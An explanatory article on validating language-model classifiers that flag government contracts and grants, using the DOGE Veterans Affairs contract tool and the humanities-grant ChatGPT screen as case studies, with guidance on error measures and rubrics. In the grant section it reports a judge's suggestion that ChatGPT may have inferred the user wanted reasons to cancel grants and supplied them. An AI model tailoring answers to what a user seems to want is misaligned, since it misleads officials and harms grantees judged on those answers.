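# Validating language-model classifiers that screen government spending for waste or fraud

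## What spending classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A spending classifier is a program that sorts government contracts, grants or payments into categories, usually so that officials can pick out those that look suspect. The newest kind relies on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that generates text in response to written instructions. Someone writes a prompt describing the categories, and a short program sends it to the model with the record of one award (a contract or grant). The model returns a category, sometimes with a short explanation. The program repeats this for each award and can process many thousands.

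A flag marks an award as suspicious. Officials who receive one may read the file, ask the recipient for documents, suspend payment or cancel the award. A flag contains much less than an audit finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes the rulebook that government auditors follow, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. Under the guidance on findings in GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, auditors should develop, where relevant, the rule or expectation that applied, the situation they found, its cause and its effect. A category from a model is at best a guess at the situation.

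Governments want such tools because they make more awards than their staff can read. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that a federal watchdog found the Pentagon had two overseers to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. The Pentagon responded by having computers do the screening. If the two overseers each worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, they would have about nine minutes per award. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief scientist, estimates from data for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Thomas also favors catching problems before the money is paid, because recovering it afterwards is slow and expensive. A classifier that makes some mistakes can still help if it shifts the overseers' time from ordinary awards to doubtful ones.

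### Four questions under one label

"Waste", "fraud" and "abuse" mean different things, and each requires its own evidence. Public debate tends to treat them as one category, and it is easy to write a prompt that does the same.

Thomas defines fraud as "obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation", and a court or other adjudicator decides whether it took place. According to GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud*, a misrepresentation is willful when a person makes a material false statement while knowing it to be false, deliberately avoiding the truth, or recklessly disregarding it. Proving fraud therefore includes proving the person's state of mind.

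An improper payment is one that the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, whether too much or too little, regardless of intent. Under federal law, improper payments include payments to ineligible recipients, payments for ineligible goods or services, duplicate payments, most payments for goods or services not received, and payments that leave out a discount the government was due. When an agency estimates its total, it must also include any payment whose paperwork doesn't show whether it was proper, so a lost receipt can raise the estimate even if the payment was correct.

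All fraudulent payments are improper, but many improper payments involve no fraud, as GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) explains, and some fraud, such as passport fraud, may cost the government no money directly. Treating all improper payments as fraud can badly distort reported fraud totals. News reports said that pandemic unemployment insurance lost $191 billion to fraud. *Improper Payment vs. Fraud*, from the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a federal oversight body, corrected those reports, noting that the Labor Department's inspector general classified only $76 billion of that sum as fraud. The other $115 billion went to other improper payments, which can include those caused by agency mistakes and confusion over the rules.

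GAO's audit guidance defines waste as spending "carelessly, extravagantly, or to no purpose", such as on needlessly expensive travel. Waste need not break any law. GAO's *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024) adds that waste involves unnecessary costs from inefficient or ineffective practices, systems or controls. Abuse is conduct that a prudent person would not think reasonable, such as having staff run a manager's personal errands, and its definition expressly excludes fraud. The audit guidance calls the determination of waste and abuse subjective, and for that reason does not require financial auditors to perform specific procedures to detect either. This subjectivity should also concern anyone who plans to use a model to detect them in bulk.

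An award conflicts with policy when it does not serve purposes that the current administration wants to pay for. People who are not auditors can raise this objection. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records showing that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, initiated terminations of science grants. The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut. Flagging an award for this reason is not evidence that a grantee lied or that an agency paid the wrong amount.

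Fraud, improper payment, waste, and conflict with policy are separate questions. Suppose a university charges $40,000 to a grant for a three-day conference. If the conference never happened and the university knew that when it sent the bill, the charge may be fraud. If the conference took place but the terms of the grant excluded conferences, the payment was improper. If the terms allowed it but the organizers hired a resort when a campus hall was available, an auditor might call it waste. If everything was in order but the agency's new leadership does not want to fund the subject, the conflict is with policy.

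| Question | What someone must show | Where the evidence lies | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A knowing or reckless false statement that obtained something of value | Claims, invoices, correspondence, testimony | A court or other adjudicator |
| Improper payment | A payment that broke a legal or contractual requirement, or was in the wrong amount | Payment records, eligibility rules, award terms, proof of delivery | Agency reviewers and auditors |
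| Waste | Careless, extravagant or purposeless spending | Prices, alternatives, the use made of the purchase | Auditors and managers, by judgment |
| Conflict with policy | A purpose at odds with current priorities | The award's description and a written policy | Responsible officials, within the law |

Award descriptions are often the easiest text to feed to a model, and they bear most directly on the last row because they give the purpose of the spending. They rarely show whether an invoice was honest, and a dishonest recipient has every reason to write an ordinary description. So a classifier that reads only descriptions may do tolerably well at matching awards to a policy but have almost no evidence of fraud to work from, even though its prompt mentions both tasks and its output combines them in one column.

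The combined label also makes the flags hard to score, because two reviewers can apply it as written and still disagree. If the model flags the resort conference as "waste, fraud or abuse", one reviewer might call the flag correct because the venue was extravagant, while another might call it wrong because nobody lied.

### Rules, matching, trained models and language models

Computer screening of public money is older than language models, and much of it involves no AI. The simplest tool is a set of rules. A person writes a condition, and the program flags every record that meets it. The Small Business Administration used a rules-based tool to screen all the loans it had made before September 2020 under the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic scheme for employers. According to Thomas, it identified $4.7 billion that had gone to ineligible recipients or for unauthorized uses. Anyone who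 doubts a flag can read the rule to see why the program flagged that record.

Data matching compares one list with another. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check payees against records of people and organizations barred from receiving money, including the dead. Treasury attributes $109 million in net benefits to the first year of access to the full federal death records. People still have to interpret the matches. In a preliminary analysis, GAO compared death records with the list of people receiving a health-insurance tax credit for 2023 and found more than 58,000 deceased recipients, about 0.4 percent of the total. In 7,000 instances the reported death came before enrollment, which is much more suspicious than a death partway through the year.

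Matching also requires identifying information that appears in both lists. GAO's *Research Security* (2024) found it challenging to determine whether federal research money had reached foreign entities of concern. One obstacle, according to ExecutiveGov's summary, is that government-wide databases lack the common identifying information needed to link those entities to funded organizations.

A machine-learning model learns statistical relationships between the features of past cases and their known outcomes. In November 2020, the Small Business Administration and its loan-review contractor introduced one to rate loan-forgiveness applications by fraud risk. They used it partly to clear batches of loans that automated screening had flagged but that looked low-risk. Thomas warned that if earlier reviewers labeled cases wrongly, the model can give false results, and that if these become too numerous,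 staff may spend more time on the model's mistakes than it saves them.

An LLM classifier needs no such history. Its user describes the category in ordinary language, and the model applies that description to free text, such as a statement of work, a grant abstract, or the narrative part of an audit report. Rules and matching handle such text poorly. Starting from a written description is also an advantage because past cases of adjudicated fraud are scarce, and a policy announced last week has none at all. One person can write the prompt and classify a whole portfolio within a day.

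To build a trained model, developers must first collect labeled cases, and they can hold some back to measure how often the model errs before anyone relies on it. The resulting error rate is only as good as the labels. An LLM classifier can be built without labeled cases, so building one doesn't produce an error rate. The model's scores on public benchmarks are not a substitute, since they come from other documents and other questions. The explanation that accompanies a flag is not a substitute either, since it comes from the same model and can be fluent when the category is wrong. To learn the error rate, an agency has to obtain reference labels, meaning answers set by reviewers or by adjudication, and compare the flags with them. The tool will still run if the agency skips that work, which is the main reason validation needs deliberate effort.

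### Where agencies use them

Several of the best-known uses concern awards that agencies had already made. Language models have marked Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation and sorted humanities grants, and the Department of Health and Human Services has an AI initiative aimed at audits. The Department of Housing and Urban Development planned a system that analyzes every check a grant recipient writes, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Auditors also use language models for tasks other than flagging awards. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general for Veterans Affairs has used Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant, to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection data.

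The Transportation Department screens people earlier, when they apply. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department has turned to AI to look for links between research grant applicants and potential foreign adversaries, as part of deeper background checks on individuals and organizations. Agencies must have research security policies to keep the work they fund free of improper foreign influence. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) gives foreign governments' malign talent-recruitment activities and the misappropriation of research findings as examples of such influence. The department's call for small-business research proposals (DOT, 2026) points applicants to new statutory requirements on foreign risk.

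A foreign link is a sign of possible risk, so it fits none of the four questions above. Its meaning depends on detail, since a joint paper from ten years ago and a current paid post at a foreign military laboratory are both links. Intelligence veterans and academics who spoke to C4ISRNET about the Pentagon's similar plan feared that such a screen would confuse the timing and nature of partnerships, and thought this could hide real espionage if humans did not make the final judgments. Links flagged in error harm individual scientists, and GAO has called on agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination. Before anyone gives much weight to the Transportation Department's flags, whichever kind of tool produces them, somebody has to establish how often a flagged link matters and how many serious ones the screen misses.

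Counting flags is not enough to answer this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026) reports on a GAO review of five agencies, which examined more than 28,000 small-business research proposals in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks. That is about six flags per hundred proposals, but the rate would be the same whether nearly all the flags were correct or nearly all were mistaken.

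### The error table

To tell those situations apart, an evaluator needs to know whether the classifier flagged each award and whether the award truly has the problem. Combining these two facts gives four groups. The counts below are invented, for a pool of 1,000 awards screened for improper payments.

| | Has the problem | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
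| **Not flagged** | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table. They differ mainly in which total goes underneath the fraction.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | Share of all screened awards that have the problem | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged awards that have the problem | 40 / 135 | 30% |
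| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of awards with the problem that the classifier flags | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of awards without the problem that it leaves unflagged | 855 / 950 | 90% |

People often confuse specificity with precision. This classifier wrongly flags only 10 percent of the 950 sound awards, but those errors make up 70 percent of its 135 flags. An official who hears only the first figure may wrongly conclude that a flag is 90 percent likely to be right.

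Overall accuracy, the share of all awards that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide for a similar reason. Here it is 89.5 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95 percent despite finding nothing.

Whether 30 percent precision is good depends on what officials do with a flag. If they read 135 awards chosen at random, they could expect to find about seven with the problem. Reading the 135 flagged awards turns up 40, nearly six times as many, so the screen is very useful for choosing what to read first. It would be a very poor basis for canceling awards, because 95 of the 135 recipients would lose awards without the problem. Milder responses can also do harm. Thomas noted that false positives can delay or deny payments to people entitled to them.

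The classifier supplies the totals on the right of the table, and everything else requires reference labels. An office that investigates only flagged awards can complete the top row and calculate precision. It does not learn about the ten cases in the row below, so it cannot calculate recall, specificity or prevalence.

Each question also needs its own table. Suppose investigators pursue the 40 improper payments, and courts eventually find fraud in four of them and in none of the other flagged awards. The same 135 flags then have a precision of 30 percent for improper payments and 3 percent for fraud.

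## What the model reads before it flags a contract

A classifier can misjudge a document because it was not given the relevant part. The best-documented case is a tool that DOGE ran on Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts in 2025. The news organization ProPublica obtained the tool's code, its prompts and the contracts it flagged, showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, and published its investigation that June.

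An executive order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, started at DOGE on March 17 and finished a first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool sorted contracts by whether they were "munchable", his word for those the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. This label covers both wasteful contracts and contracts that conflict with policy, and has little to do with fraud. Lavingia later told PBS News that DOGE had found no examples of fraud at the department, according to *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

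### Two passes over the first few pages

The program sent each contract to the model twice, both times cutting the file off after the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. According to a comment in the code, the cut was meant to keep the text within the model's input limit. Much of the prompt appears in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis.

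In the first pass, the model was instructed to find ten facts, including the contract number, the number of any parent contract, the vendor, the total value, and whether the document modified an earlier contract. It was to write "Not found" for any fact it could not find.

In the second pass, the program asked the model whether the contract was munchable. It supplied the same opening 10,000 characters, not the facts gathered in the first pass. The prompt classed direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, as Level 0, and necessary consultants whose work the department could not bring in-house as Level 1. Both levels were safe from cancellation. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service that employees could easily take over. Of the long lists that followed, one exempted audits, inspections and accreditation reviews, and another named "soft services"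 to cut, including data management, recruitment and "healthcare technology management". For maintenance contracts, the model also had to consider whether the price appeared reasonable.

A system prompt, a set of standing instructions, came before both requests. It contained rules on what to cut, so the model received them even when it only had to copy out a contract number. Experts told ProPublica that such irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

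Some of the rules also conflict. The prompt treats "healthcare technology management" as munchable, but hospitals commonly use that term for looking after medical equipment, and another rule protects the maintenance of critical medical equipment. An open-ended contract for supplying bedside nurses would count both as direct patient care, which is safe, and as staffing, which is munchable. A better model would not settle such cases, because the rules support both labels.

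Lavingia gave VA employees the results as a list, with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below.

### What the screen got wrong

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that such errors occurred sometimes because the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount, and sometimes because the model picked an irrelevant number from the page.

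The error was detectable without opening a contract. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would total about $37 billion. According to a press release from VA (2025), the department had nearly 90,000 contracts worth more than $67 billion, so about 1 percent of the contracts would have accounted for more than half of the money. Sorting the value column and looking for repeated figures would have revealed the problem in a minute.

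Several of the flagged contracts were for internet service at VA offices. The model explained that connectivity is "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably provide it. The model had identified the service correctly and applied its rule fairly, but the rule was bad, so more pages would probably not have changed its answer.

The model also flagged many audit and compliance contracts, although the prompt exempted such work. In one case, it wrongly classed the work as a soft service even though it had described it as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

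The clearest case of missing information is a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. The model answered "not found" for every field but still flagged the contract, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support and "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices. The prompt protects the maintenance of critical medical equipment, so that description would have favored keeping the contract. A bad scan or several pages of boilerplate at the front could have kept the model from seeing it.

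ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analyzing blood samples for a research project. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how the reporters used contracting websites to confirm each cancellation, then tried to reach people who knew what the contract was for.

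At least two dozen flagged contracts were cancelled, but that does not show that the flags caused the cancellations. The department had announced 585 cancellations in early March, before Lavingia wrote the tool, so it had other ways of choosing contracts. These cases help show how the tool fails, but they can't be used to estimate its error rate because the reporters went looking for mistakes.

The prompt also contained a short list of clarifications "based on past analysis errors". Each was an instruction to flag something, such as backup administrative roles or the management of drugs over their lifecycle. ProPublica found no clarification that dealt with a contract flagged by mistake. Lavingia thought the list probably came from a session where someone at DOGE complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. Corrections like these can raise recall, but without others that address mistaken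 flags, they also tend to add false flags.

### The replies

Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes and said he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He blamed a lack of time and proper tools. Thirty days was too short to review some 90,000 contracts by hand, and he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had it under contract. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, a blog post that quotes his account, reports that security policies kept him from installing Git and Python, two basic programming tools, on his government laptop. He also said VA staff later corrected the errors in contract values, and that no contract ended without human review.

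The deadline is a good reason to automate some of the work, but it does not explain why the tool extracted contract values from the files when public databases already held them. The older model's input limit prevented the program from sending a long contract in one request, but the program could have sent it in pieces.

The department called its review a "commonsense precedent". In a later ProPublica report, its press secretary said decisions were based on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by career experts, contracting officials and senior leaders. The evidence on such reviews is mixed. Before the tool existed, a senior health official's objections halted a round of cancellations, according to The Spokesman-Review. But *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) describes very short deadlines.

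There is also reason to doubt that staff reliably caught wrong values. Two members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) asked the department's inspector general to review the cancellations, including the use of AI. The resulting report found that the VA had terminated contracts worth $1.1 billion, not the $120.9 billion it had initially reported (Oliverio, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, 2026). The department's list to Congress valued one item at more than $21 billion when it was worth about $74 million (Bureaucracy Times, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million*, 2026). The inspector general attributed the inflated figures to a faulty dashboard and to officials unfamiliar with contracting terms, so they are not evidence against the language model. But a value almost 300 times too large still reached Congress, which suggests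 that later correction by staff is a weak safeguard.

### Tests that would have exposed the faults

**Comparing fields with public records.** An evaluator can check the extracted fields against USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. The database has tracked all contracts and grants worth more than $25,000 since 2007, according to *DOGE touts billions in canceled government contracts* (McCullough, 2025), so a $35,000 contract should be there. The evaluator matches each file to its record by contract number and scores each field separately, because an average over all the fields can hide one that is usually wrong. The model's answer may agree with the record, disagree with it, or be "not found". A wrong amount does more damage than a missing one because the reader can't tell from the output that it is wrong.

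Someone then has to open a sample of the files where the amounts differ. If the model copied the amount correctly from an outdated contract, a better model will copy the same amount, and the agency needs to find the current file. If it mistook the price of one item for the total, a better model or prompt may help.

The evaluator also has to decide what "total value" means. It could be the money committed so far or the ceiling, which is the most the government could spend if it used every option. POGO objects that DOGE's savings totals assume every contract would have reached its ceiling. A single contract can also cover many separate orders, according to the inspector general's report quoted in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). Comparing one order with the ceiling of its parent contract would produce a false alarm.

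Official records can mislead too. GAO used USAspending and other public databases to examine the savings DOGE had posted online. According to Defense News (2026), GAO found that one military health contract on DOGE's list of terminations was never terminated. Databases also change. FedScoop reported that the Federal Procurement Data System, long the government's repository for contract data, closed in February 2026 and that SAM.gov replaced it. An evaluator should therefore record which database supplied each answer and when.

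If a reliable database already holds a field, an agency should look it up there. Extracting the field from the file is then useful mainly for checking that the file and the database record describe the same contract.

To test the effect of truncation, the evaluator can measure file lengths to see how many contracts a 10,000-character limit cuts short, then run the same model and prompt on the first 10,000 characters and on the whole file. If the whole file is too long for the model, the program can extract the relevant facts from one piece at a time, then ask for a decision based on all of them.

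The total number of flags can hide how much the extra text changes the model's decisions. Suppose a model screens 400 contracts twice, first with only the opening of each and then with the full text. It flags 90 both times, 45 only from the opening, and 15 only from the full text. The total falls by 30, from 135 to 105, but 60 contracts have changed category. Reviewers should read those 60, because extra text can mislead a model as well as inform it. Running the model again on identical text shows how many contracts would have changed category anyway.

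**Moving the deciding clause.** A model can receive a whole contract and still miss a sentence deep inside it. To test this, evaluators choose contracts whose correct category depends on one clause, such as the sentence identifying ceiling lifts as safety devices. They make copies of each contract with the clause placed near the start, just after character 10,000, in the middle and near the end, changing nothing else. Then they record how often the model chooses the right category at each position. DOGE's program would have failed whenever the clause came after its 10,000-character cutoff. For a model that receives the whole contract, the test shows whether accuracy drops as the clause moves.

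The inserted clause should not repeat the prompt's wording, or the model may succeed by matching phrases. Some files should contain a late amendment that reverses an earlier clause, because the first relevant sentence is not always the one in force. Inserted sentences can stand out from the text around them, so the set should include real contracts in which the deciding passage already comes late.

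**Allowing the model to abstain.** In the published portions of the prompt, the second pass offers "munchable", "not munchable" and, for contract modifications, "N/A". A file with too little information to decide has no category of its own. Adding "insufficient information" as an answer is easy, but the agency also has to find out whether the model uses it at the right times. One way is to take 100 contracts that reviewers can decide from the file, then make a second copy of each with the deciding passages removed. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

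| Version of the file | Flagged | Not flagged | "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding passages present | 38 | 54 | 8 |
| Deciding passages removed | 21 | 17 | 62 |

The model abstains on 62 of the 100 files where it should abstain, and on 8 where it doesn't need to. It flags 21 of the 100 without an adequate basis (bottom row), which repeats the ceiling-lift mistake. It also wrongly clears the remaining 17, in the same row, without evidence.

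An agency should publish the abstention rate next to precision, because a model that decides only the easy contracts can have excellent precision while leaving most contracts undecided. A contract should not count as cleared when the model abstains. Its file needs to go to a person who can find the missing pages. If the first pass returns "not found" for the vendor, the value and the description, the program can skip the second pass and report an unreadable file without any judgment from the model.

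### What newer models fix and what they leave

Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models could accept inputs more than 50 times as long as the excerpts in the VA screen. That is over half a million characters, enough to fit many contracts without cutting them. Stronger models should also be better at choosing the right amount from a page that lists several and at following a long list of exemptions. Models connected to a database can look up the amount instead. An agency still has to run the tests on its own files, because a model that can accept a long contract may still miss a clause on page 180.

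Giving the model more text can make a bad instruction more harmful. The VA prompt told the model to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion but did not define the category. This instruction produced very few flags, and procurement experts thought information about these topics was unlikely to appear in the first few pages. A model that reads the full file will encounter more passages that might qualify, including standard equal-opportunity clauses in older contracts. Without a definition, it could flag contracts for language unrelated to the service the VA is buying.

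A contract usually doesn't contain enough information to judge whether its price is fair, because it gives the price the government agreed to pay but not what other buyers pay for the same thing. The VA's own contracting officers get help judging prices. They must ask the inspector general to review or audit any sole-source healthcare proposal (one without competing bids) that they expect to cost at least $400,000 a year, according to VA OIG's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2024 Preaward Audits for Healthcare Resource Proposals* (2025). For drug contracts, VA OIG produced 16 such reports in fiscal year 2025, covering 1,043 items.

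Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury, told ProPublica that he saw no way for a language model to judge these prices without a lot of specialized training. Giving the model comparable prices along with the contract might also work. An agency could test this approach on proposals that the inspector general has already reviewed, leaving the inspector general's conclusions out of the model's input.

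In-house capacity is even harder to judge from a contract file, which doesn't show how many qualified employees the VA has, whether they have time, or whether it may hire more. Yet in a third of cases, the model's explanation was that the department could do the work itself. Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from bringing work in-house.

The right answer can also change while the contract stays the same. GAO reported that the VA cut its contracting staff by about 15 percent between April and November 2025, and U.S. Medicine reported that some VA acquisition offices had scaled back their work because of staffing gaps. A judgment that employees could take over a contract's administration might have been reasonable in March and wrong by the end of the year. Even when employees could do the work, canceling the contract may not save money. Cary Coglianese, a University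 of Pennsylvania law professor, told ProPublica that some services on the prompt's in-house list are cheaper to buy from contractors.

A model can reasonably extract what a contractor does, at which hospital and for whom. To decide whether the department should do that work itself, someone has to compare those facts with current staffing and costs.

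## Deciding what counts as a correct flag

Nobody can score a flag as right or wrong unless someone has defined what the category covers, even if the model read the whole file. A 2025 screen of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work such as historical research, archives and documentary films, lacked such a definition. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used ChatGPT to look for grants with links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A "Yes" from the model indicated only a possible conflict with the new administration's policy, not fraud. Scholarly associations sued, and the government had to hand over the prompts, spreadsheets and testimony, so outsiders can trace how each label came about.

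### A category without a definition

McMahon, the federal judge who ruled the grant terminations unconstitutional, describes Fox's method in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Fox took the short description of each grant from an agency spreadsheet and sent it to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and explain its answer in under 120 characters, roughly twenty words. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, posted the evidence online, and its summary, ACLS (2026), adds that the prompt barred the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox specified the length and style of the answer, but he admitted that he did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term.

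The president's orders would not have helped much. One of them defined "gender ideology", but The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* points out that the orders hardly described DEI. The words "at all" made the problem worse because they set the lowest possible threshold, and almost any project about people has some connection to diversity if a reader looks for one.

Fox and Cavanaugh also gave the model very little information. Cavanaugh testified that they did not look at grant applications or project websites, and that he thought the spreadsheet's descriptions were thorough.

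Some of the answers are wrong under any definition. One grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarized the project accurately, and added "#DEI" without naming any connection. Another grant paid for a new heating and cooling system at a North Carolina museum. According to *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026), ChatGPT's explanation was that better preservation would give "diverse audiences" greater access to the collection.

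Rogelberg counted 11 grants for such equipment in the spreadsheet, of which ChatGPT flagged two. It flagged the second for "addressing environmental sustainability", which is not DEI. Comparing near-identical awards is an easy way to check whether a classifier applies a stable rule, and it requires no reference labels. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That may have happened in some cases, but ChatGPT did not flag nine of these 11 grants.

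Whether other answers are right depends on the definition of DEI. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman at the time, went through five of them under oath in *Videotaped Deposition of Michael P. McDonald* (2026) and rejected them all. His reasons amount to a narrow test, under which a grant involves DEI if the money pays for preferences among people or for pushing an agenda. The table gives illustrative scores for the same five flags under that test and under a broad one, which a grant meets if its subject touches on race, ethnicity, sex or disadvantage.

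| Grant that ChatGPT flagged | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana during Reconstruction | Correct | Wrong |
| Digitizing African American newspapers from California | Correct | Wrong |
| Workshops for instructors, meant to benefit "under-served students" | Correct | Cannot tell from the description |
| Documentary on baseball in the United States and Japan | Arguable | Wrong |
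| Digitizing flap books, whose pages have parts that readers lift | Wrong | Wrong |

With the broad test, at least three of the five flags are correct. With the narrow test, none is confirmed. The model's output is identical in both columns, so there is no such thing as its accuracy on these grants until someone picks a test. (The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the five because they looked weak, so neither score says anything about the rest of the list.)

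### What the figure of 1,057 counts

Neither of the numbers Rogelberg reported in the press for the screen is an accurate count of ChatGPT's work. Rogelberg writes that DOGE analyzed 1,163 grants with ChatGPT and that 1,057 were flagged, which would be 91 percent.

The smaller problem is that the total reported in the press, 1,163, appears to be the number of the spreadsheet's last row. McMahon cites the answers as cells C2 to C1163, a range of 1,162 cells, and ACLS also puts the number of descriptions at 1,162.

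The 1,057 comes from a different spreadsheet, a list that Fox sent McDonald in March 2025. The figure appeared when a lawyer scrolled to the bottom of the list during the deposition. The list combined two sources. For grants that the endowment's own staff had already marked, the reason column contains only "NEH identified DEI involvement". *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026), another exhibit in the case, also has a row with that phrase as the entire rationale. According to ACLS, Fox designated all the staff-marked grants as DEI. TribLive also ties the 1,057 to the first spreadsheet the DOGE team made.

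On March 28, Fox sent McDonald a list of about 440 active grants that DOGE had flagged and staff had not. If the March lists cover the same pool of grants, more than half of the 1,057 came from the staff's ratings. ChatGPT's own flag rate is unknown until someone counts the answers that begin with "Yes." in those 1,162 cells, so 91 percent should not be used as that rate in the meantime.

A third figure measures how often DOGE canceled the grants on its cancellation lists. The lists held about 1,477 grants, and McMahon found that only about 40 from the Biden years were spared, so DOGE canceled about 97 percent of them. That figure includes grants canceled for reasons other than DEI.

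### Two rival sets of human labels

NEH staff had rated the agency's grants before DOGE screened them. According to *historical review of grants* (Wolfson, 2025), an email from a senior NEH official to Fox and Cavanaugh, program directors rated each award their own offices had made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or N/A for its involvement with DEI, gender ideology or environmental justice. McDonald and Wolfson then spent parts of two days reviewing the ratings. A lawyer for the plaintiffs put the number of grants marked for termination at 647, and McDonald had no reason to doubt it.

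Fox kept the staff's positive ratings and looked for more among the other grants. In *NEH Grants*, an email to McDonald and Wolfson, Fox (2025) attached two lists and stressed that staff had rated every grant on them N/A. The lists alone can't be used to measure precision. It is zero if the staff ratings are the reference labels, because only grants rated N/A could get onto the lists, and 100 percent if DOGE's labels are the reference, which would mean the staff missed every one of these grants. To measure precision, someone who belongs to neither side has to read the applications.

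McDonald's objections form a second set of labels. On April 1, 2025, he wrote to Fox that many of the projects due for cancellation were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and DOGE rejected his advice. He gave more detail in the deposition ten months later.

Neither set can be treated as the truth, although both came from people who knew the agency. Each director rated grants that his or her own office had made, and Wolfson's email gives no sign that a second person rated them independently. It is also unclear which ratings on the four-step scale count as a "yes". McDonald said that a high rating would generally lead to termination, while he took a second look at the medium and low ones.

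The staff's labels could be as doubtful as the model's. The staff rated a summer institute on the history of American environmental policy as high. Asked why, McDonald pointed to a mention of emissions-driven climate change and said the grant most likely conflicted with the order on environmental justice. He then conceded that he would have to look at the application to say what the project would do.

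McDonald's own labels have other weaknesses. He had helped review the staff ratings, so his opinion is not independent of them. In the deposition, he gave his answers to an opposing lawyer, one short description at a time, after reading ChatGPT's reason aloud.

The category also changed while people were labeling. Fox's March 28 email said the 440 grants were to be reviewed for "DEI or wasteful spend". The spreadsheet had the same dollar total as one he had sent nine days earlier, which he had described as a list of DEI flags alone. When the lawyer asked whether the flap-book grant was there for DEI or for waste, McDonald did not know. He called judgments of waste subjective: "One man's serious humanities project strikes another person as ridiculous." A reviewer who finds no DEI in such a grant has not shown that the flag was wrong, because the combined label also covers waste.

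### Building reference labels

The remedy is to write the definition first, in a rubric that defines the category in a sentence, then lists what counts, what doesn't, and which documents a reviewer may use. The exclusions usually matter most. A DEI rubric with the rule "words such as diverse, inclusive or access are not enough by themselves" would have prevented the museum's heating system from being flagged. The rubric would also need a rule on whether studying a minority's history counts. Congress had told the endowment to support work on minority cultures, so leaving that question to a chatbot was a serious omission.

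Waste needs the same treatment and is easier to define for one kind of purchase at a time. Here is an invented rubric for software licenses.

| Part of the rubric | Rule |
|---|---|
| Category | The agency paid for licenses it had no use for |
| Include | For 12 months, the agency assigned fewer than half of the licenses to anyone |
| Exclude | The vendor sold no smaller package, or a written hiring plan explains the spares |
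| Evidence | Contract, assignment log, purchase justification |
| Indeterminate | The log is missing, or it covers less than 12 months |

People can dispute the 50 percent line, but they should do so before the labeling starts, because an agency that has already seen the classifier's score can move the line to get the score it wants.

Two experts then label each award without seeing each other's labels or the model's flag and explanation. The sample should mix flagged and unflagged awards, or the experts will know how the model classified each one. Fox's lists, by contrast, put a ready-made reason beside each grant. When a reason is fluent, a busy reader may agree with it after checking only that it sounds plausible.

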